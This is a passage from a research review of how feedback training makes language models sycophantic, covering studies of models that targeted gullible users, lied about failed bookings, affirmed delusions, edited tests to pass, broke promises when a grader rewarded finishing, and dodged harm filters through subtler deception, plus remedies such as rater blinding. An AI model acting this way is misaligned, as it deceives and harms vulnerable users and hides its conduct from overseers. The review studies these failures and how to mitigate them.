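The third premise is that training leads a policy to use what it infers about its raters. Researchers have tested this by training policies on feedback from raters whose preferences the policy can infer from the prompt.

### Chatbots trained on thumbs up and thumbs down

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained chatbot. In each round, the policy talked to simulated users, and another language model supplied the users' feedback. The researchers then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make responses like the best-rated ones more common and those like the worst-rated ones less common, and began the next round with the updated policy. This algorithm uses individual responses marked good or bad,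 the kind of feedback companies get from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for four settings. In the first experiments, every user gave *gameable* feedback, meaning that the chatbot could get a good rating by harmful means:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting something harmful the user wanted to do, such as theft or drug use | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
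| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim it had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Getting an undecided user to try something harmful, which the user then enjoyed | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user's stance | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Only the therapy and politics settings produced sycophancy. In the booking setting, the policy exploited the user's inability to see the error message. In the advice setting, it raised its ratings by changing what users did.

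The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This is surprising because the theory of amplification predicts slow change when a response is rare, and the starting policy rarely behaved harmfully, although it already agreed with users a lot on politics. Repeated rounds of training were apparently enough to overcome this. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

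The politics setting is most like the father's question about cake, because the policy had to work out the user's opinion from the question. But every user in that setting rewarded agreement, so the policy did not have to learn which raters to agree with.

### When only a few users reward harm

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic. Most users now gave good ratings for appropriate advice, and only a minority, the gameable users, rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior. The chatbot could also see background traits that Claude had written for each group. The gameable users' traits implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the other users' traits implied that they made their own decisions.

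Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while responding appropriately to nearly everyone else. In one example, changing only the user's character traits in the prompt changed the response from appropriate to harmful. The policy also targeted gameable users when the background information did not describe them as gullible.

This is strong evidence for the third premise, at least in simulation. The policy learned, without being told to, to use information about its raters because this raised its reward. But the information was about what each user would reward, not what the user believed. Users in both groups wanted to do something harmful, and the policy learned which users would approve of encouragement.

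The result also shows why an average reward gap can be misleading. Suppose that encouraging harmful behavior earns 1 point more than good advice from a gameable user and 1 point less from anyone else. If 2% of users are gameable, the average gap is 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, which strongly favors good advice. But a policy that can tell the users apart can earn more by encouraging harmful behavior only in the gameable ones than by giving everyone good advice.

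How much better depends on its accuracy. If the policy sorts users correctly with probability *a* and encourages only those it takes to be gameable, its average gain over giving everyone good advice is

0.02*a* − 0.98(1 − *a*) = *a* − 0.98

Targeting therefore increases reward, compared with giving everyone good advice, only if the policy classifies users correctly more than 98% of the time. At 90% accuracy, it would lose more reward by misjudging ordinary users than it would gain from gameable ones. At 99%, among 10,000 users, a targeting policy would encourage 198 of the 200 gameable ones and 98 of the other 9,800.

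If a share *f* of users is gameable, the threshold is 1 − *f*. A policy needs an accurate model of the rater to exploit a small minority, but a rough one is enough when most users are gameable. The fourth premise should therefore matter most where raters differ and few of them reward agreement. A real policy would have a less sharp threshold, because it could target only the users with the clearest cues.

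The experiment did not test this relationship between accuracy and targeting. The cues were traits written into the prompt specifically to separate the two groups, and real users may reveal less about themselves.

### Trusting and skeptical users

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, built a similar environment with a less direct cue. Each prompt contained summaries of the user's past conversations, followed by a question about a delusional idea, such as whether new streetlights were hiding cameras to watch the user. One of the conversations revealed whether the user trusted AI. A trusting user might have asked the assistant to grade students' papers without human review, while a skeptical one might have said they would check its information online.

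A judge model rewarded responses to skeptical users for meeting reasonable criteria, such as suggesting that the user talk to another person, and rewarded responses to trusting users for agreeing with the delusion. In the streetlight example, a response to a trusting user praised their intuition, cited a supposed 2023 study and told them to trust their instincts.

In the sugar story, such a policy would agree with a father who had taken the chatbot's word before and correct one who usually looked things up, even if both held the same belief and stated it equally plainly. The policy would only need to infer how each father judged answers.

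Biddulph and Carroll used reinforcement learning in this environment to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers. When the trained model agreed with a trusting user's delusion, its reasoning rarely mentioned that it was basing its answer on the user's trust. The researchers expected this because they had deliberately chosen strategies that a model can carry out without written reasoning. Even so, a developer who reads the reasoning could miss a policy that treats some users differently from others.

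The researchers also optimized the model's instructions instead of its weights. A second language model read a sample of responses and their rewards, then rewrote the instructions to earn higher rewards. The rewritten instructions often stated the strategy clearly. In most runs, the second model was explicitly asked for instructions that exploited the reward, which helped make the strategy visible. But a comparison without that request suggested that the instructions were still easier to monitor than the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. When another language model removed the harmful instructions, the original model agreed with fewer delusions.

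The experiment shows that a language model can discover an incentive to distinguish between users and write it down. The researchers built that incentive into the reward, so the experiment does not show how often real ratings create one.

### Filters, safety data and tests

It might seem easy to catch a chatbot that encourages drug use. Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards during training, and neither worked reliably.

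**Adding safety data.** The researchers mixed two datasets of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses into every round of training. Harmful behavior in the therapy setting fell only slightly, even when these datasets made up as much as 75% of the data.

GPT-4o mini removed harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried filtering with a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point harm scale, and the rejected responses as examples of what to avoid. The filters often reduced harmful behavior, but none was clearly the best.

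In the booking setting, filtering made the deception subtler. It stopped the policy from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, which users would probably have discovered. Instead, the policy learned to discourage the user from traveling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most overtly harmful responses, but the policy still learned harmful behavior from borderline cases that got through.

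A filter that removes only the responses it detects as harmful also changes what earns the most reward, which is now responses that please the user without looking harmful. The researchers gave the policy no information about the filter, and training on the responses that passed it was enough to produce the shift in the booking setting, so the shift doesn't show that the policy had a model of the filter.

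Standard tests failed to detect much of the problem. On two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and a test for toxic language, the trained policies often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users had been gameable, there was no difference. Adding safety data improved the test scores even where it failed to reduce the harmful behavior.

These tests lack the cues the policy had learned to respond to. General tests of commercial chatbots have the same weakness, so flat or falling scores do not rule out sycophancy toward particular kinds of users. A developer could look for it by testing prompts that resemble the training data and varying only the information about the user. In such tests, language models could detect the overtly harmful responses in the therapy and politics settings, but they often missed the subtler behavior in the other two.

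Williams and colleagues also asked a policy trained with 10% gameable users to reason in writing before it responded, which it had not done in training. This reasoning almost never led it to avoid the harmful behavior. It usually argued that encouraging the user was good for them, sometimes after misreading the situation in a way that made this plausible. The researchers call this *motivated reasoning* but caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

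The main weakness of both studies is that no real person gave the ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic, especially in the advice setting, where harmful choices reliably led to pleasant results. They argue that only a small minority of real users would need to give such feedback. That is plausible, but a developer would also have to collect enough of it, and the policy would need consistent enough cues to learn to identify those users. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed that feedback from real users can contribute to sycophancy, but it did not show that a policy had learned to target particular users.

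### Raters who leave no trace in the prompt

When paid annotators judge answers to other people's questions, the prompt usually contains nothing about the annotators, so the policy can only learn what works on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues therefore expect users' feedback to be easier to exploit than annotators' feedback, except where annotators also write the prompts, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

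Anonymous raters can still share weaknesses. For example, the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues all worked under a time limit, and they approved more programs after RLHF even though hardly more of the programs were correct.

Earlier experiments often used rewards designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues instead used ordinary training methods and widely accepted rewards, and they call the result *U-Sophistry* (the U is for "unintended"). Their study is an important addition to the simulated experiments because real people made the judgments.

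A convincing wrong answer can win approval from a hurried evaluator who has no opinion on the subject, so winning approval this way is not necessarily sycophancy. Separate raters therefore remove the incentive to tailor answers to individual raters, but not the incentive to exploit weaknesses that most raters share. Under these conditions, a policy should benefit less from better inferences about a particular person, but knowing how people in general judge answers could still help it gain approval.

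### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Each of these policies could have learned to associate certain prompts or styles with high reward without representing a rater. Højmark and colleagues designed a method to test for such a representation. They changed what a model believed its grader rewarded and measured how much the model's behavior changed.

The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals that presented the grader's preference as fact. The documents described what graders reward but never how models behave, so the model had no example to imitate. The researchers didn't just state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it, or recognize it as a test and do whatever it thinks the test rewards. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader's preference and a user's as a test and wrote its code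 the way the user wanted.

#### Why the experiment needs two copies

Suppose the documents describe a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code, and the model starts using them. It may use them to get the grader's approval, or because it infers that users like them too. The documents may also have made the model more likely to use them just by mentioning them.

To rule out these explanations, the researchers set the grader against a rival, which could be users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks and the rival prefers single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define the *grader gap* as

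rate of double quotation marks in the first copy − rate of double quotation marks in the second copy

Both copies read about both styles, so the mention of double quotation marks can't explain a difference between the copies. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the rival.

The researchers first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader when the two conflicted. The original model had already favored the grader, and the training to please users had been the least successful, so this doesn't necessarily mean the method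 failed. But the method was least convincing on the version trained to please users, and pleasing the user is the disposition closest to sycophancy.

#### The o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four copies of o3 saved at different points in its capabilities training. They measured three features of coding style on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the gap in favor of the grader grew during training, whichever rival the documents set it against. This growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. When the documents set two of the rivals against each other, the gap between them changed much less.

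The promise-breaking experiment used the same method, but honesty and finishing the task replaced the two coding styles, and the grader's rival was OpenAI's leadership. Reversing the documents raised the rate of broken promises from 24% to 40% in the early copy and from 9% to 87% in the late one.

Compared with the opposite documents, the documents about a grader that rewarded finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early copy and 68 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, also showed a small difference in the early copy and a large one in the late copy.

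The late copy's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. Most of its change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A policy that responds strongly to its grader can therefore behave better if it believes the grader rewards good behavior, but it might stop if it no longer believed this.

#### Models trained to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to earn reward by editing the tests meant to check their work. This training raised the average grader gap on one feature of coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

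The documents never mentioned editing tests. Both models seem to have learned a broader tendency to follow the grader, as well as a particular trick. Redwood Research had separately noticed that the gpt-oss model learned reward-seeking faster than the Kimi model and did it more explicitly, which fits the difference in gaps.

Exploiting a reward differs from seeking it, though. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a well-known AI that earned points in a boat-racing game by spinning in circles. It exploited the reward without having any concept of reward. A model that avoids cheating because it expects a grader to notice is seeking reward, even though it behaves as intended.

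The same distinction applies to the father. A policy that agrees with him out of habit is sycophantic but not reward-seeking. If it instead corrects him because it believes the grader checks facts, it is seeking reward without being sycophantic.

### Using a belief and having an accurate one

The grader gap measures how strongly a model's beliefs about its grader affect its behavior, not how accurate those beliefs are. The researchers deliberately taught the models false beliefs. The method therefore tests the third premise more directly than the fourth.

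The two premises are connected, because accuracy matters more to a policy that acts on its beliefs. Suppose a grader rewards finishing the task, and a policy recognizes this with probability *q* and otherwise believes that the grader rewards honesty. If beliefs formed in ordinary training had the same effect as the implanted ones, the late copy of o3 would break its promise in

0.87*q* + 0.09(1 − *q*)

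of cases. Improving *q* from 50% to 100% would raise the rate from 48% to 87%. In the early copy, the same improvement would raise it only from 32% to 40%. A better model of the grader would add 39 points of bad behavior in the late copy and 8 in the early one.

Whether a more accurate belief makes a reward-seeking policy behave worse depends on what the grader rewards. If the grader rewards honesty, better inference would make the policy behave better. The late copy would break its promise 48% of the time if it were guessing what the grader rewards, and 9% of the time if it always recognized it.

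#### From promises to sycophancy

The grader in these experiments is not the user, and the documents often described the two as wanting opposite things. Following such a grader is not sycophancy unless the policy models the grader as rewarding agreement with the user.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could measure other dispositions, but they have not applied it to sycophancy. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on documents in which graders reward agreeing with users' mistakes and developers want those mistakes corrected, and a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. If the first copy agreed with the father about sugar much more often than the second, its beliefs about the grader would be causing it to agree.

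That experiment might also clarify a result from *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, in which models followed a user's false belief about as much whether or not they were told that only a private factual grader would see the answer. The models were told this in the prompt, and they might have doubted or ignored it. Fine-tuning them to believe it would be a stronger test.

There is also some evidence that beliefs about graders affect models in ordinary training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 tracked how exploitable its training environments were, and that suppressing its internal representation of a grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward. The changes were mostly in style and presentation, so they are evidence that the model used the representation, but not that using it caused serious misbehavior.

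### Why training might favor seeking reward

The evidence that reward-seeking grew in o3 comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to reproduce this growth in Olmo 3, using copies from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but did not find it. Different models, training tasks or amounts of training could explain this, or the documents meant to change the model's beliefs may not have done so in a way that affected its behavior. Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result is hard to interpret because they had to refine their own documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably.

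In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Olmo 3's tendency to match users' opinions rose during the same kind of reinforcement learning. If both results hold for the same version of the model, it became more sycophantic without becoming measurably more reward-seeking. A habit of agreeing with users would be enough to explain that.

Whether training produces a habit or a more general strategy may depend on how varied the training is. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler mathematical model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking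 dominant even if it starts out very rare.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a policy behaves as intended at first, except that it uses a habit suited to the task 1% of the time and reasons about the grader 0.01% of the time. Both strategies earn more reward than the intended behavior. Each unit of training on a strategy multiplies its weight by *e*, or about 2.72. There are ten units of training in total, and a habit learned in one environment is useless in the others:

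| Share of behavior after training | One environment | Ten environments |
|---|---|---|
| Habit suited to the environment | 99% | 1% |
| Reasoning about the grader | 1% | 68% |
| Intended behavior | Under 1% | 31% |

With one environment, the habit prevails because it was more common at the start. When there are ten, each habit gets only one unit of training, while reasoning about the grader gets ten. The example assumes that this reasoning works equally well in every environment. It would work less well if the policy often misjudged what a grader would reward, so a better model of graders would help it spread.

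The same logic may apply when raters differ. If nearly all raters reward agreement, a policy can earn most of the available reward by agreeing with everyone, so it gains little from knowing who they are. If some reward agreement and others reward correction, a policy that can tell them apart earns more than one that treats them all the same. Using a more varied group of raters could then reduce indiscriminate agreement while increasing the reward for working out which users want agreement, as long as the prompt shows who they are.

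## Hiding beliefs from the policy or the rater

A policy can tailor its answers to raters only if it can tell what they believe or want, and raters can reward a match with the user's belief only if they know what that belief is. *Rater blinding* means withholding such information from the policy, the rater or both. Prendergast's manager could do this by withholding her estimate until the worker had reported. A developer could remove the father's opinion about sugar from the prompt before the policy reads it, or have someone who never sees that opinion rate the answer.

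Developers can blind in four ways, which weaken different premises of the main argument:

| Form of blinding | Premise it weakens | Use in training so far |
|---|---|---|
| The policy does not see the user's stated belief | The policy can infer what raters believe | Only indirectly, by training models to answer as if they had not seen it |
| Someone other than the user rates the response | Raters reward agreement | Common, but apparently without a controlled comparison |
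| The rater does not see the user's stated belief | Raters reward agreement | Apparently untested for stated beliefs; one experiment hid what simulated users wanted from an automated judge |
| The policy cannot tell which rater it will get | The policy can infer what raters believe | Tested with simulated users |

A rater who isn't the user has less reason to enjoy hearing that the user was right, and may notice what a flattering answer leaves out. In live chats about personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues found that the affirming chatbot mentioned the other person less often than the disapproving one, and less often encouraged the user to consider that person's perspective. Users still rated the affirming replies higher.

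### Telling a model to ignore the user's side

The simplest approach is to leave the belief in the prompt and tell the model to disregard it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared this with hiding the information. The study used 60 constructed disputes, such as one between roommates who disagree about when to wash the dishes. Each prompt gave both people's accounts in full, labeled one "my side" and the other "their side", and asked the model which person it would side with. Swapping the labels changed which person was the user but left both accounts the same. The study also varied which account came first, making 240 prompts.

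They measured sycophancy as

log odds of siding with person A when A is the user − log odds of siding with person A when B is the user

A model that judged only the accounts would score zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 16.10 on average, and GPT-4.1 scored 9.34. A model with a score of 9.34 would side with the user about 99% of the time in a dispute it otherwise considered evenly balanced, whichever of the two people was the user. Qwen favored the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 favored the other person in a minority of them.

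None of three instructions removed the bias: not to be sycophantic, to ignore the fact that one of the people was the user, and to answer as if the model didn't know which one was. Qwen's score stayed above 11 with all three. GPT-4.1's score fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 with the last two, but the instruction not to be sycophantic pushed it to −5.94, a clear bias *against* the user.

#### Asking a blinded copy

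A model can't discard information it has already processed, but a developer can run a fresh copy without that information. Christian and Mazor gave a copy of each model the same dispute with the sides relabeled using random letters, such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". The copy couldn't favor the user because nothing in its prompt showed which person was the user. They then showed the copy's answer to the original model, which still had that information.

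Both models usually adopted the copy's answer. This brought their answers closer to the blind ones than any instruction had, and left a much smaller bias toward the user. But they did so more often when the copy agreed with the user. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time in that case and 76% otherwise. The paper gives 94% and 89% for Qwen, which are hard to reconcile with Qwen's overall rate of 85%. The difference was statistically significant under most of the instructions.

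Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they sided with the user even after seeing an unbiased answer. A simpler explanation is that the models treated the copy's answer as one more piece of information, which didn't always outweigh their bias toward the user. Shapira and colleagues found that models are particularly likely to adopt an answer returned by a lookup tool, even a wrong one. The copy's answer also came from a tool, so a general tendency to accept tool outputs could explain much of the improvement. Under either explanation, a developer can see each time a model overrides its blinded copy, which an ordinary conversation wouldn't reveal.

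The method worked because the researchers hid the user's identity themselves. When the models could decide whether to consult a copy of themselves, they rarely did so in the disputes, and when they did, they often gave the copy too little information to judge the case.

A blinded copy can also test whether a model detects when an opinion has influenced its answer. In one example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a user shares a post by someone who doesn't tip when picking up food, and says the author is in the wrong. A model agreed in 4 of 5 samples, but without the user's opinion it said the opposite in 14 of 15. The test question is whether the conclusion would have changed if the user hadn't given an opinion. The samples without the opinion provide the correct answer, so the test doesn't depend on the model's own account of its reasoning.

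### Rewording the user's claim

A developer can also reword a claim so that it no longer shows what the user thinks. "I'm convinced that sugar makes children hyperactive" could become "Does sugar make children hyperactive?" *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers turned each of 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships and health into ten matching claims. Some were plain statements, while others began with "I believe", "I am convinced", "the user believes" or "the user is convinced". Two judge models scored the responses for excessive agreement, flattery and three similar behaviors.

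Responses to questions showed almost no sycophancy, but responses to claims showed more, especially when the user sounded certain. The researchers then tried several remedies. The table gives their estimates of sycophancy in log-odds, where lower is better. Only figures in the same column are comparable, because the columns come from separate analyses.

| Remedy | All claims | First-person claims |
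|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | 1.42 |
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Having the model reword the claim as "the user believes" | | 1.19 |
| Having the model reword the claim as a question | 0.16 | |
| Having a separate model reword the claim as a question | −0.55 | |

The best remedy had a separate model reword the claim and pass the question on, which came closest to real blinding. When one model both reworded the claim and answered the question, it had already read the original wording. Christian and Mazor found a similar limit in their tests on race and gender, where adding a redacted version to the same conversation did not reproduce a model's blind decisions.

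Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" did little to reduce sycophancy, perhaps because the new wording still identifies the belief as the user's. Presenting the user as someone else hides more, and the models tested by Li and colleagues criticized a narrator more readily when the prompt presented the narrator as someone other than the user.

Some users have found these methods themselves. One user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) recommends asking about both the benefits and drawbacks of a food, because the model then "can't predict what you want to hear".

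Dubois and colleagues did not test whether rewording makes answers more accurate, since their questions had no clear answers. Part of the improvement may come from the scoring, because a neutral question contains no opinion for a response to agree with. They also warn that automatic rewording could subtly change what the user meant, particularly on medical and mental health topics. For instance, someone convinced they should stop taking a prescribed drug may need a more urgent reply than someone asking whether people ever should.

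### Training with information hidden

All of these remedies work on finished models. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) hid the user's opinion as a way to train the model itself. They recorded a model's answer to a question with no opinion in the prompt, then added a user's preference for a wrong answer and fine-tuned the model to give its original answer anyway. A second version of the method trained the model's internal activity, instead of its words, to stay close to what it had been without the opinion.

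Both versions made Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Google models less likely to adopt wrong answers suggested by users, without lowering their accuracy on ordinary questions. The prompt still contains the user's belief, but the model learns not to act on it, so the method weakens the third premise but not the second. It needs no rater or answer key, but it preserves whatever the model would have answered without the user's suggestion, including its mistakes. The users in the training and test prompts always suggested wrong answers, so a model that had learned to ignore every suggestion would have scored perfectly.

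#### When the policy cannot tell what users want

Reinforcement learning can have a different result, because a policy can still learn to please raters it can't tell apart. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to comfort simulated users, with the users' emotional reactions as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The policy couldn't see which ones, and the researchers varied their share from 0% to 50%.

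They then gave the policy 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half from people the forum had judged at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. The original model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. Training without validation-seekers left the rate almost unchanged, at 34–36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised the rate by about 3 to 4 points, depending on the judge model.

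Posters gained little by asking the policy to say directly if they were wrong. Across the runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they made this request and by 13 when they did not.

The policy had not become worse at telling who was at fault. Zhang and colleagues separated that ability from the general readiness to endorse with two measures from signal-detection theory:

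*d′* = z(endorsement rate, not at fault) − z(endorsement rate, at fault)

*c* = −½ × [z(endorsement rate, not at fault) + z(endorsement rate, at fault)]

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d′* means that endorsements track fault more closely, and a lower *c* means that the model endorses more readily. The original model endorsed 61% of posters who were not at fault and 34% of those who were, which gives a *d′* of about 0.69 and a *c* of about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered *c* by 0.46 and raised *d′* slightly, by 0.12, so the policy endorsed posters more readily whether or not they were at fault.

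When the policy could read each user's goal during training, it endorsed at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the original model had. Better information about the raters therefore made the policy more sycophantic toward people who wanted validation and less so toward the others. When the goals were hidden, the policy could not target people this way, but it became more sycophantic toward everyone, including people who wanted the truth.

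One reason may be that the reward did little to discourage the policy from endorsing other users. The policy seldom challenged them during training, so it had few chances to learn that some would have preferred a challenge. The users' goals were also hard to predict from their opening messages, with a balanced accuracy of 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Hiding the audience from a trained model may not help either. In the earlier test by Shapira and colleagues, telling models that only a private grader would see their answers made little difference. The researchers checked that the models understood this arrangement and could use it in a separate decision where it affected the score.

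#### Blinding the judge

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the users' emotional reactions with ratings from a language model that couldn't see what each user wanted and whose instructions didn't mention agreement. With these ratings, raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% still increased endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty, by 13.1 percentage points compared with 17.4 under the original reward.

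The judge was only partly blind, because it read the whole conversation, including the users' responses to the policy. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the emotional reactions they were meant to replace. If the father writes "Finally, someone who gets it!", a judge can tell that the answer pleased him without knowing what he believed beforehand. A stricter test would hide everything the user wrote after the policy's reply.

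Another option is to limit what the reward model can learn from biased ratings. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward from separate scores for behaviors such as overstating certainty. One score recorded whether a model treated people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefited. When the researchers added gender stereotypes to the preference data, ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the policies trained on them, while the score-based reward largely blocked it. A reward model that can't represent whether a response matches the user's belief might block a preference for agreement in the same way, unless it learned to reward something that often accompanies agreement, such as warmth. The experiment didn't test this, because it hid the direction of a gender bias rather than a belief.

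#### Separating the user from the rater

InstructGPT's contractors mostly rated answers to other people's prompts, so this kind of blinding is not new. But no experiment seems to have trained one policy on users' own ratings and another on strangers' ratings of the same conversations.

Zhang and colleagues provide a weak substitute by comparing released chatbots with the models they came from. For MINT-4B, which had learned from a third party's judgment of its empathy, endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty rose little or not at all. For a model trained on simulated users' own reactions, it rose by 3 to 6 points. But the smaller MINT-1.7B also became more likely to endorse these posters, and the chatbots differed in data and training methods as well as rewards.

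### Beliefs that show in the wording

Even if a developer deletes every sentence that begins "I think", the rest of the prompt may reveal the user's belief. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health conversations with chatbots, found that people seeking treatment advice often asked leading questions, such as whether a particular drug would treat their condition. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point about everyday advice. Someone who asks how to approach a "difficult coworker" has already implied who is to blame. The father likewise reveals his belief if he asks how to keep the children calm without cake.

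Automatic redaction can miss much plainer clues. In Christian and Mazor's experiments, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18–33% of the requests meant to hide a person's gender from its blinded copy, and Qwen did so in 65–78%. A policy's answer can also reveal the belief to a blinded judge, for example by opening with "You're right about sugar".

### Errors that most raters share

A policy with no information about a particular rater's beliefs can still fit its answers to what most raters believe. Suppose that 70% of parents believe the sugar story, and that each parent gives 1 point more to an answer that fits their own view. If parents rate the answers to their own questions, the policy scores highest by confirming the story to believers and denying it to skeptics, so 70% of parents get a false answer. If a different parent, chosen at random, rates each answer instead, confirming the story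 scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points more on average than denying it, regardless of who asked. The policy then scores highest by giving everyone the false answer.

If only 30% of parents believed the story, using random raters would have the opposite effect, reducing the share of false answers from 30% to zero. Separating the user from the rater makes the policy match the majority's opinion instead of the user's, which helps only on subjects where the majority is right. Hiding the user's opinion from these raters would change nothing, because they reward answers that match their own opinions.

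### Losing information that a good answer needs

A user's opinion can be evidence. In the earlier worked example, it justified raising an estimate from 20% to 37%. Hiding the opinion from the policy prevents excessive agreement but leaves the estimate at 20%.

Instructions can cause a similar loss. Shapira and colleagues tried system prompts that warned models against sycophancy and mentioned only the user. The models then followed the user less, but also trustworthy sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 among the commercial models).

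A redaction tool would therefore have to remove the father's theory about sugar but keep his daughter's peanut allergy and his preference for fruit. It isn't always clear what to remove. "She goes wild after every party" suggests what he believes, but it is also an observation that a good adviser would want to explain.

### A judge that misses the missing correction

Hiding the belief from the judge can also make a sycophantic answer look harmless. Suppose the father says that sugar makes children hyperactive and asks whether to leave out the cake, and the policy replies that fruit would be a lovely alternative. A judge who sees the whole message can tell that the policy left a false belief uncorrected, but one who sees only the question about cake has no reason to mark the reply down.

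Hiding the user's belief from the judge thus removes a reason to reward agreement, but the judge then can't penalize a response for staying silent about the belief. Even a judge who sees the belief may not be able to tell whether the policy agreed because of it. Gaebler and colleagues therefore let their grader compare the response with others written to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed.

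## Rewards that do not depend on the rater's belief

Hiding the father's opinion stops a policy or a judge from responding to it, but can also remove information that a good answer needs. A developer could instead leave the opinion in the prompt and change the reward so that the policy gains nothing by agreeing with it.

Changing only the user's stated belief should not change which substantive answer earns the most reward. If saying that sugar doesn't make children hyperactive earns the most with a father who doubts that it does, it should also earn the most with a father who believes it does. Requiring every reply to earn the same reward whatever the user believes would be too strict, because the believer may need to hear why so many parents share his belief, while the skeptic may need only a short confirmation.

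Such a reward leaves the policy free to know what the father believes but makes that knowledge worthless for choosing a verdict. Let *r*(*b*, *a*) be the reward for giving answer *a* to someone with belief *b*. The most that a policy can gain by knowing each person's belief is

average over *b* of [highest *r*(*b*, *a*)] − highest [average over *b* of *r*(*b*, *a*)]

The first term is what a policy earns by giving each person the answer they rate highest, and the second is the most it can earn by giving everyone the same answer. Suppose 70% of parents believe the sugar story, and each parent gives 1 point to an answer that matches their own view and 0 to any other. A policy that can tell the parents apart earns 1 point on average. Without that knowledge it earns at most 0.7, so the knowledge adds 0.3 points. If the same answer earns the most with every parent, the two terms are equal and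 the knowledge adds no reward, though the policy can still use it to explain the mistake better.

A reward can meet the requirement and still favor false answers. A reward that always favored blaming sugar would meet it, and so would ratings from randomly chosen parents, most of whom believe the story.

### The smallest penalty on agreement

Training increases agreement with a false belief when agreeing responses have larger exponential weights than corrections. Itai Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that prevents this. They consider every policy that agrees with the false belief no more often than the base policy does, and choose the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. They prove that RLHF arrives at this policy if it uses the reward

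*r*_corrected(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ(*x*) × *A*(*x*, *y*)

with the penalty

λ(*x*) = max{ 0, (1/β) × log(*m*₁/*m*₀) }

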